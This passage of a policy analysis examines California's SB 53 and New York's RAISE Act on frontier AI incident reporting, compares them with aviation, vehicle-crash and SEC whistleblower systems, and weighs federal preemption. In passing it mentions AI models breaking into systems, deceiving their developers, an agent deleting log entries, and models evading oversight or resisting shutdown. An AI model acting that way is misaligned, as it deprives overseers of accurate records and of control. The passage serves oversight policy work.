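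SB 53 gave legislators a reason to hold that particular hearing, but they would probably have held one without it, since they had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Until legislators introduce the bills, nobody can tell how much of the package will amend SB 53 and how much will create separate duties.

### Anthropic's letter to the Governor

On 15 October Anthropic sent Newsom its own proposals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, independent assessors would report the risks they found to the attorney general. If he concluded that a company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a court to suspend their use, including inside the company, or stop their development.

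The proposal addresses SB 53's lack of a process for turning a warning about risk into an order to stop. It would also rely less on the developer's own account. Assessors would have access similar to what banks give their outside auditors, with limits on sensitive customer data and technical details unrelated to risk. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying assessors directly. The authorities would rate assessors on their reasoning and record of finding risks, and could assign them to companies by lottery or rotation.

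Anthropic also proposed that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months. SB 53 already requires more frequent summaries of risk from internal use, but those are confidential. Regular public reports would let outsiders check whether a company had changed its assessment of a danger, though companies might leave out details they would share privately with officials.

Accounts of the letter differ on kill switches. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic opposes requiring developers to build switches that shut down entire models, and prefers narrower steps such as disabling one agent or cutting off a customer. Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks every frontier company should be able to stop its models quickly, but warns that a law focused only on shutdowns would give a false sense of security. Both report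 that Anthropic prefers targeted measures in most cases.

Rozen reports in *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir* that OpenAI sent its own recommendations on 20 October. The company also supported shutdown controls and independent auditors, but Infobae reports that it did not propose letting a government block a dangerous model.

Anthropic's letter was a response to Newsom's order, so SB 53 influenced it at least indirectly. Politico reported that Anthropic had also given federal legislators a draft law that would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds almost match SB 53's, so the draft may have drawn on that law's definitions. The thresholds would be less of a problem in a power to block models than in a reporting duty, because officials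 could act on the risk without waiting for the harm.

### Independent assessment in California and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 about a week before his September order. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

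In his order, Newsom asked whether the state should require frontier developers to undergo independent checks, although that article's headline suggests that the laws require audits. The two laws mainly establish who may do this work and how. Under the order, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish application procedures and criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to meet further requirements for auditors. If legislators require independent checks early in 2027, the state may have no approved organizations ready to carry them out.

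Neither the July attack nor SB 53 fully explains these laws. EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* shows that by mid-June 2026, Bauer-Kahan and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had announced that they would make their bills work together. At that stage, SB 813 would have created a commission to write voluntary standards for many industries. The two legislators justified their bills by citing harms ranging from fraud and job losses to psychological harm to children.

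SB 53 still helped the new assessors, because those that check frontier developers can compare the developers' published frameworks with what they do. Newsom's order would tie the assessors' work much more closely to SB 53 by applying independent verification to the law's documents. But McNerney and Bauer-Kahan could have created their system for assessing AI products without SB 53.

Illinois went further with its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which requires independent audits. It covers much the same subject as California's SB 53, but that alone does not show that its drafters borrowed California's definitions. The evidence of borrowing is stronger for New York, which adopted California's definition of a reportable incident months before the Hugging Face attack.

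### What each action drew on

None of the actions is known to have used an incident report, a risk summary or a protected disclosure made under SB 53. These documents are confidential, so we can't rule it out, and the table relies on publicly visible links.

| Action | What it drew on | Evidence for a link to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. OpenAI* | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance law, subpoenas and OpenAI's admissions | Weak: SB 53 does not appear in the caption or opening paragraphs; possible help from new staff or protected employees |
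| September executive order | SB 53's definitions and required filings, Cal OES, and the shutdown idea from SB 1047 | Strong: the order cites SB 53 and proposes changes to its reporting duty |
| November recommendations | SB 53's deadline and whistleblower protections, Cal OES, and new ideas about shutdowns and automated AI development | Strong for reporting and whistleblowing; weak for the rest |
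| Bills promised for 2027 | The Assembly's review of SB 53 and the Governor's recommendations | Moderate: the review provided the occasion, but there were no bills yet |
| Anthropic's letter | The Governor's request for proposals, and the attorney general's office | Moderate: its risk reports would extend an existing duty |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Separate bills on AI assessment already under way by June | Weak when the laws passed; stronger if assessors start checking SB 53 documents |
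| Illinois SB 315 | A similar approach to frontier AI, with mandatory audits | Unclear: similarity alone does not show borrowing |

New York's attorney general relied on older laws when she asked for complaints in September, while her new AI unit will enforce the RAISE Act. According to Myrow, fifteen states other than California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. Few states have a frontier AI law, so most of the fifteen cannot have relied on one of their own.

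### Whether SB 53 helped or delayed stronger rules

The simplest explanation for the states' response is that the break-ins frightened people. This fits the timing well, since Newsom issued his order less than nine months after SB 53 took effect and cited the recent revelations. It also explains why states without a similar law took an interest in OpenAI. Without SB 53, Bonta could still have sued under the same laws, and the Assembly could still have held its August hearing.

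The incidents only partly explain the changes that officials proposed, some of which built on SB 53. Without that law, Newsom could still have asked for a kill switch and auditors inside laboratories, but California would have had no state reporting duty to widen and no required frameworks to verify. Legislators would first have had to decide which companies to cover, what those companies should disclose and which office should receive the disclosures, all of which SB 53 had settled at least provisionally.

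SB 53 influenced the response partly because its reporting duty did not cover the incident. In August, Cal OES answered that OpenAI did not meet the threshold, which gave legislators a specific gap to fix.

SB 53's contribution is easy to exaggerate, because without it legislators could still have revived SB 1047, which defined reportable incidents more broadly. With SB 53 in place, though, the state could build on a portal that was already running and an existing requirement that companies publish frameworks.

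SB 1047 is also central to the argument that California lost time. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom made a mistake by rejecting it in favor of a narrower law. Newsom's order supports this criticism to some extent. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

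But the veto came a year before Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 did not cause that delay. To argue that SB 53 held back stronger rules, critics would need to show that California would otherwise have passed something tougher in 2025 or early 2026. The best candidate is the earlier, broader draft of SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The compromise deprived California of a better law only if Newsom would have signed the stronger draft, rather than vetoing it as he did SB 1047 and leaving the state with no law.

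SB 53 may still have reduced the pressure for further rules during its first months. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that provisions on outside audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He seems to have expected to wait about a year before reopening the question, but Newsom reopened it in September, after the break-ins. Any delay SB 53 caused after taking effect was therefore probably short.

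On the evidence so far, California acted mostly because of the incidents, while SB 53 made some of the proposed changes easier to write. The 2027 legislative session will be a better test of whether the law also makes them easier to pass. Widening the definition of an incident would amend a duty that SB 53 already imposes, while an emergency shutdown power would be new. If legislators pass the wider definition quickly but keep arguing over the shutdown power, that would suggest SB 53 helped, though the definition might also be easier to pass because it would require less of companies.

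## What do older reporting systems show about which channels grow and which stay idle?

Eleven months is too short to tell whether people will use SB 53's channels, but four older American reporting systems have run for five to 50 years. They cover stolen personal data, near misses in aviation, crashes of automated vehicles and securities fraud.

### Data breach notices

California passed the country's first data breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A business or state agency that holds residents' personal data must tell them when it believes an outsider has obtained the data in unencrypted form, even if no one has yet used the data to steal from them.

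In 2005, California was the only state that required companies to notify people when their personal data was stolen. That year, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and people in other states demanded to know whether theirs had been taken too. Most states passed similar laws within a few years, and Alabama, the last of the 50, followed in 2018.

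Data breach disclosure laws spread widely, but their benefits were more modest. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the different dates on which states adopted the laws to estimate that they cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. A notice reaches customers after their data has been stolen, and it helps only if they act on it.

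California's breach law spread to other states because ordinary people received the notices and complained. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, so a report to Cal OES is unlikely to cause an outcry in another state. The breach law also has a lower threshold for reporting. A company that loses 600 Californians' Social Security numbers must tell them and send a sample notice to the attorney general, who publishes it, even if nobody misuses the numbers. Under SB 53, a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights to Cal OES until someone gets hurt.

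### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such a warning to everyone else.

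The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, responded by paying for a national reporting system and asking NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and NASA has no part in punishing pilots or investigating accidents. Pilots send most of the reports, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers also use the system.

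As an incentive to report, the FAA will not fine a person or suspend their certificate for a violation if they send NASA a report within ten days, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the person's first in five years. The FAA may still record that a violation took place.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.

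The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, 90,100 in all of 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. The number fell to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the pandemic's effect on flying, and was back up to 106,087 in 2023. By the end of 2023, analysts had sent 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or roughly one for every 278.

Many of the resulting changes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The FAA found a discrepancy between two charts of a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. The reports also contributed to larger reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical stages of flight.

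Most of this evidence comes from the system's own staff, who acknowledge that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. The FAA notes that some people don't know about the system, others judge an event too minor to report, and some file mainly to reduce their own blame.

How people can report also greatly affects how much they report. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 1% of the system's yearly total to about 10% after controllers got their own reporting program, which began sending copies to NASA in November 2009. Controllers are unlikely to have suddenly begun making ten times as many mistakes, so many had probably been seeing problems without reporting them.

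### An early-warning rule that warned too late

One road-safety reporting channel failed to give officials the information they needed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, already had "early warning reporting" rules when companies began testing automated vehicles on public roads. The rules required some manufacturers to report deaths and injuries every quarter.

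NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why these reports were inadequate for automated driving. Manufacturers had to report a fatal crash only if an outsider had made a claim or alleged a defect, and small manufacturers did not have to report injuries. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automated systems, and companies that only operated the vehicles usually did not have to report. Quarterly reports also came too late for investigators to examine crashes while the evidence was fresh.

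The older rules may have worked well enough for faulty brakes in cars that millions of people owned. They failed for a new technology because they depended on harm occurring and someone then complaining about it. SB 53 also depends on harm occurring first, though it does not require a complaint.

### The 2021 order on automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing powers to order named companies to report crashes directly to it. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention. A crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

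Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

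NHTSA's reporting period starts when a company receives notice of facts or allegations that meet the criteria, even if it has not verified them. A newspaper story or a customer's complaint is enough. NHTSA rejected a proposal to add independent verification because it would delay the reports. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger is closer to this standard than California's "discovery", but a developer can argue that an unverified allegation does not give it a reasonable belief.

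The order currently names 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 9,574 filings a year, including some 3,704 initial reports on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving, with updates making up the rest. It expects each report to take a company about two hours.

Reports on automated driving have grown quickly. Jang (2026), in the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined the public files and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other cases outside the study's scope. That left 828 crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, about 20 a month, and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, about 81 a month. The average rose even though NHTSA narrowed the reporting duty in June 2025. This does not show that the vehicles became more dangerous, because companies may have driven them more, and NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage.

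NHTSA says it has used the driver-assistance reports in many investigations. It also publishes the data every month, after removing personal details and the limited information that companies may claim as confidential. This lets outsiders do work that the agency has not done. Jang, for example, compared driverless vehicles with human drivers and found that the driverless vehicle was much less often the one that rear-ended another.

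Jang also found that companies' written accounts omit information. Jang had a language model read each account, then compared its answers with the fixed fields that companies fill in on the same form. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the written account gave no sign of police involvement. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model recognized only seven of them from the company's wording. Part of that gap may be the model's error. Still, SB 53 could have the same problem, because its incident report consists mostly of a company's own explanation.

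NHTSA has relaxed its crash-reporting order, which used to require reports of the most serious crashes within one day. Its staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies called the agency immediately about notable crashes anyway. New York's 72-hour deadline will therefore be more useful than California's 15 days only if someone in the DFS office acts on a report promptly.

Until 2025, NHTSA also required each company to file a report every month, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. It dropped this rule to save work. For frontier AI, the same rule would take little work, since five developers would file only 60 such statements a year. It would also make a lack of incident reports easier to interpret, because a developer hiding an incident would have to make a false statement rather than just stay silent.

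### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with the company, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event on 3 October and filed its one-day report later the same day. Neither that report nor the ten-day report of 11 October mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

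NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). If the agency had relied on the written reports alone, it might have learned about the most alarming part of the crash much later.

Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for improving its reports. It also had to report every 90 days on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures, and meet with NHTSA every quarter for at least two years. The company checked its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.

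Other consequences came sooner. According to Newsday, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's license to carry passengers without a driver, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash. The department had the power to revoke the license because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Neither Cal OES nor the DFS office issues frontier developers a license it could revoke.

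The possible fines are similar. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so two defective reports could cost a large developer up to $2 million. But the violation would be harder to prove. NHTSA's form requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", which made Cruise's omission easy to identify. SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement describing the incident. A developer that reported a model's deception but left out what the model did afterwards could claim to have complied.

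### Paying whistleblowers

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They can receive 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. The payments come from a fund that lawbreakers pay into.

The table shows the program's last two fiscal years. The figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), except the total number of tips in 2024, which comes from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

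| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most frequent senders | Awards | People who received awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Fewer than 11,000 | More than $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | More than $60 million | 48 |

The total number of tips grew by about 8% from 2024 to 2025. Excluding two people who sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and some 12,000 in 2025, it grew by more than a third.

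Awards fell by about three-quarters over the same period. Constantine Cannon, another law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes a decline in both awards and activity in *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026), but the number of tips does not support the claim about activity. An award comes only after a successful case, often years after the tip, so one year of low awards may not discourage people. A few large payments also distort the totals. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, more than a third of that year's awards.

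Some tips clearly helped the SEC. One alerted its staff to a possible ongoing fraud and led them to open an investigation, and the whistleblower received about $2 million. In another case, an insider explained complicated transactions and identified witnesses but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money when it closed the award claim.

These figures do not measure how many people would have come forward without the chance of an award. Dodd-Frank also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and some people report fraud because they are angry about it. But an award can compensate someone for risking a career, which a right to sue may not do.

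SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award, and copying the SEC's percentages would add little incentive to report. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at that amount, so a single violation would never qualify. Even without the SEC's minimum, a 30% award would be at most $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. California would need much higher penalties, or a separate fund, before awards could persuade someone in his position.

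### Scoring the two laws

Five features help explain why people used some of these channels and why the older road-safety rule failed: a low threshold for reporting, protection or reward for the reporter, staff to read the reports, power to follow up, and publication. The table rates SB 53 and the RAISE Act against the older systems on each feature. The ratings are judgements, and New York's depend partly on plans that officials have not yet carried out.

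| Feature | Older example | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Automated vehicles: a crash likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage | Low: three of the four kinds of incident require harm | Low: the same four kinds, though a reasonable belief is enough |
| Protection or reward | ASRS waives penalties; the SEC pays awards | Medium: protects covered employees, but offers no award and gives developers no leniency | Low: no whistleblower section, though New York's general labor law gives good protection |
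| Staff to read reports | ASRS: two analysts screen every report | Low: no dedicated funding, and no public account of who reads the reports | Medium: developers will pay for an office that has begun hiring |
| Power to follow up | NHTSA can demand answers and seek penalties | Low: Cal OES can only ask, though the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Medium: the DFS office may require more information by regulation |
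| Publication | NHTSA publishes reports monthly | Low: a yearly anonymized summary | Low: a yearly report from 2028 |

The reporting threshold probably matters most. Good staff and strong powers are of little use if companies don't have to report the relevant incidents. NHTSA was a capable regulator, but its older reporting rules still missed the crashes it needed to know about.

A reporting threshold can also be too low. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions because they seldom helped its investigators, and it declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. ASRS collects reports of near misses, but it needs a large expert staff, and only a small fraction of the reports reveal a hazard worth an alert. Both records support an intermediate threshold for AI, such as a duty to report a model's intrusions into other people's systems.

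The low rating for staff in California may be too harsh, since Cal OES may be reading everything carefully. Its first yearly report should offer some evidence. A report that explained common causes and warned other developers would justify a higher rating, while a count of incidents alone would support the low one.

ASRS has grown for 50 years without any authority to correct a hazard, which complicates the case for stronger powers. It relies on volunteers, who might stop reporting if the people who read their reports could also punish them. NHTSA needs authority because it compels companies to describe events they might prefer to hide. SB 53 also compels companies to report, so NHTSA is a better model than ASRS for its mandatory reports.

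The ASRS model would suit individual engineers who notice something odd before it becomes reportable. Cal OES could in principle receive such reports because it cannot fine anyone, but California would first have to guarantee confidentiality and clearly protect employees who report only to Cal OES.

### How far the comparison holds

There are far fewer frontier developers than pilots or investors, so even a successful AI channel would receive few reports. ASRS can wait for dozens of pilots to complain about the same runway, but an AI office might see a dangerous behavior only once, so it would have to study each case closely instead of relying on patterns. Reporters would also be harder to keep anonymous than a pilot at a large airline.

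Outsiders can also see a car crash more easily than an AI incident. Police, witnesses, the other driver and local reporters may know about a crash, and NHTSA compares the companies' reports with police records, news stories and complaints. If a model deceives its developer, there may be no outside witness, so a reporting duty that works for cars could fail for AI unless employees also come forward.

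Frequent reporting matters more when products change quickly. NHTSA keeps monthly deadlines for less serious crashes because manufacturers can change their vehicles' software at any time, and it thinks quarterly reports would be too slow. AI developers also replace their models often, so some of the models involved in 2026's incidents may be out of use by the time Cal OES publishes its first yearly summary in January 2027.

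A more basic difficulty is that "incident" has no agreed definition. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. OpenAI's 80 losses of control might be 80 incidents, or far fewer if many had the same cause.

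In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how far the number of entries in a database can differ from the number of cases. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases. The 12 entries they found for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few described large groups of users. The number of cases therefore grew at least 5,000-fold while the number of entries grew sixfold.

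Mengesha and colleagues also explain that a rising count can have three causes: people report more of what happens, they use AI more, or each use becomes more harmful. Telling these apart requires a measure of use, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes companies include in an incident report. Anthropic provided one voluntarily when it disclosed three break-ins in about 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. There is no public total of tests for OpenAI's figure of 80, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests were unusually dangerous or it ran a very large number of them.

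## Could federal action end or absorb the state channels?

Older reporting systems took years to become useful, as their staff learned what to ask and accumulated reports to compare new ones with. If Congress or a court ended the two states' reporting duties in 2027 or 2028, California would keep a small file of reports about models that companies had probably already replaced. New York would have a few specialists with no new reports to review. It would probably also lose the assessments that fund them, because developers owe those only to cover the cost of running the RAISE Act.

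### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for example when a company cannot obey both. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

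An executive order lets the president direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, but it generally cannot cancel a state statute. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI incidents, so SB 53's reporting duty has little federal law to conflict with, and a developer that sends Cal OES a short form breaks no obvious federal rule.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties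 group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Under the order, the task force still has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

It is unclear whether the task force has taken any action over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over a different law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced that act with a version that EPIC said dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had reasons other than the lawsuits, but the case shows that a state can give up part of a law without losing in court.

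The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told a leader of Utah's Senate in writing that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such pressure is likely to work better on states that have not yet passed a law than on California, where officials are trying to expand theirs.

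President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no reporting duty that a court could enforce, so it cannot displace the state channels or substitute for them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could end the state duties, and the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, having developed it from their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within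 hours. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state law only on incident reporting, independent auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The ban on enforcement suggests that the clause covers existing laws, though California might argue that its existing duties are not new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws targeted. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft.

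In return, the bill would create a broader federal reporting duty. It defines critical safety incidents using the same four categories as SB 53, but breaches of model weights and losses of control would count even if they caused no death or injury. A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes its main terms.

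| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Not reportable unless the deception clause applies | Reportable | Reportable if a model tries to evade oversight or resist shutdown |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 7 days from discovery |
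| Who receives reports | Cal OES | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Those that Commerce judges capable enough to pose significant risks |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, said exactly this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the term applied.

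Penalties would also be heavier. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who opted in to receive the reports.

That opt-in would let states keep receiving some information. A state attorney general could receive incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. But the bill does not offer copies to Cal OES or the DFS office, whose staff are meant to learn to read such documents. The opt-in also depends on procedures that the Under Secretary may write but does not have to.

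The bill would leave two gaps. First, the ban on state reporting duties would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a reporting channel. For up to six months, developers might not have to report ordinary incidents to anyone. Second, the federal duty would cover only frontier models, while the ban would cover state reporting duties for any AI model. No state could then require reports on models below the federal computing threshold, such as the one that Anthropic says was involved in its break-ins. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it.

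Whistleblower protection would fare better, because the bill preempts developers' duties to disclose and report, while SB 53's ban on retaliation concerns disclosures by employees. Covered employees could probably still warn the attorney general of a catastrophic danger. If SB 53's transparency rules were void, employees could no longer usefully report violations of them, but California's general whistleblower law would protect employees who reported violations of the federal act.

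### Where the bill stands

By early December the FRONTIER Act did not appear to have moved beyond committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but it is unclear whether he got one. Moran's bill went to Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

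On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised proposal that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

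A federal floor would not necessarily preserve California's current reporting duty. SB 53 gives developers five times as long to report as the July bill's 72 hours, and it doesn't cover most events in which nobody gets hurt. Unless a court looked at the law as a whole, the duty would be among the weaker state rules that are preempted. New York has the same 72-hour deadline as the bill but shares California's narrow definition of an incident. If California first adopted the 48-hour deadline and wider definition that Newsom's advisers recommended, its duty would be much more likely to survive.

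From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A federal law of either kind will therefore need Republican support.

### The federal-equivalence clause

Both laws let the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not preempt state law. In California, Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to its own channel. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53's incident reporting rules and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. In New York, the DFS office may likewise accept compliance with an equivalent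 federal rule.

After designation, a developer could opt into the federal standard by telling Cal OES that it intended to follow it, and could later change its mind. California would treat the developer as complying with SB 53's reporting section for as long as it followed that standard.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would easily pass California's test because they are faster and broader. It is less clear whether Moran's bill would pass. Its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's, but Commerce could leave out models that SB 53 covers. In New York, a seven-day deadline might not count as equivalent to the state's 72 hours.

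Suppose Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules without the preemption clause, and Cal OES designated them. If the developer in the earlier hypothetical, whose agent deleted log entries, chose the federal route, it would report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Cal OES would not receive the report unless federal officials or California's attorney general passed it on.

Cal OES would then have less to analyze and report to the Legislature each year. If four of five large developers chose the federal route, the yearly report would describe incidents only at the remaining one, and Cal OES could hardly keep that developer anonymous.

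But the office should continue to receive summaries of internal-use risk, because the duty to send them is in a different section of SB 53. Its portal would still take tips from the public and reports from developers that had not switched to federal reporting. The attorney general would still receive employees' disclosures, and could seek a penalty from a large developer that broke the federal rule, because SB 53 treats that failure as a violation of California law. But the state would no longer receive that developer's reports, so he would need to learn of the failure from someone else.

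Designation is also reversible. Cal OES must withdraw it if the federal rule no longer meets the test, for instance after a later administration weakens it, and developers would then have to report to California again. This protection depends on the office's ability to resume the work, so it would need to keep some trained staff in years when few reports came in. If Congress had preempted the state duty instead, only Congress could restore it.

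### What each outcome would leave

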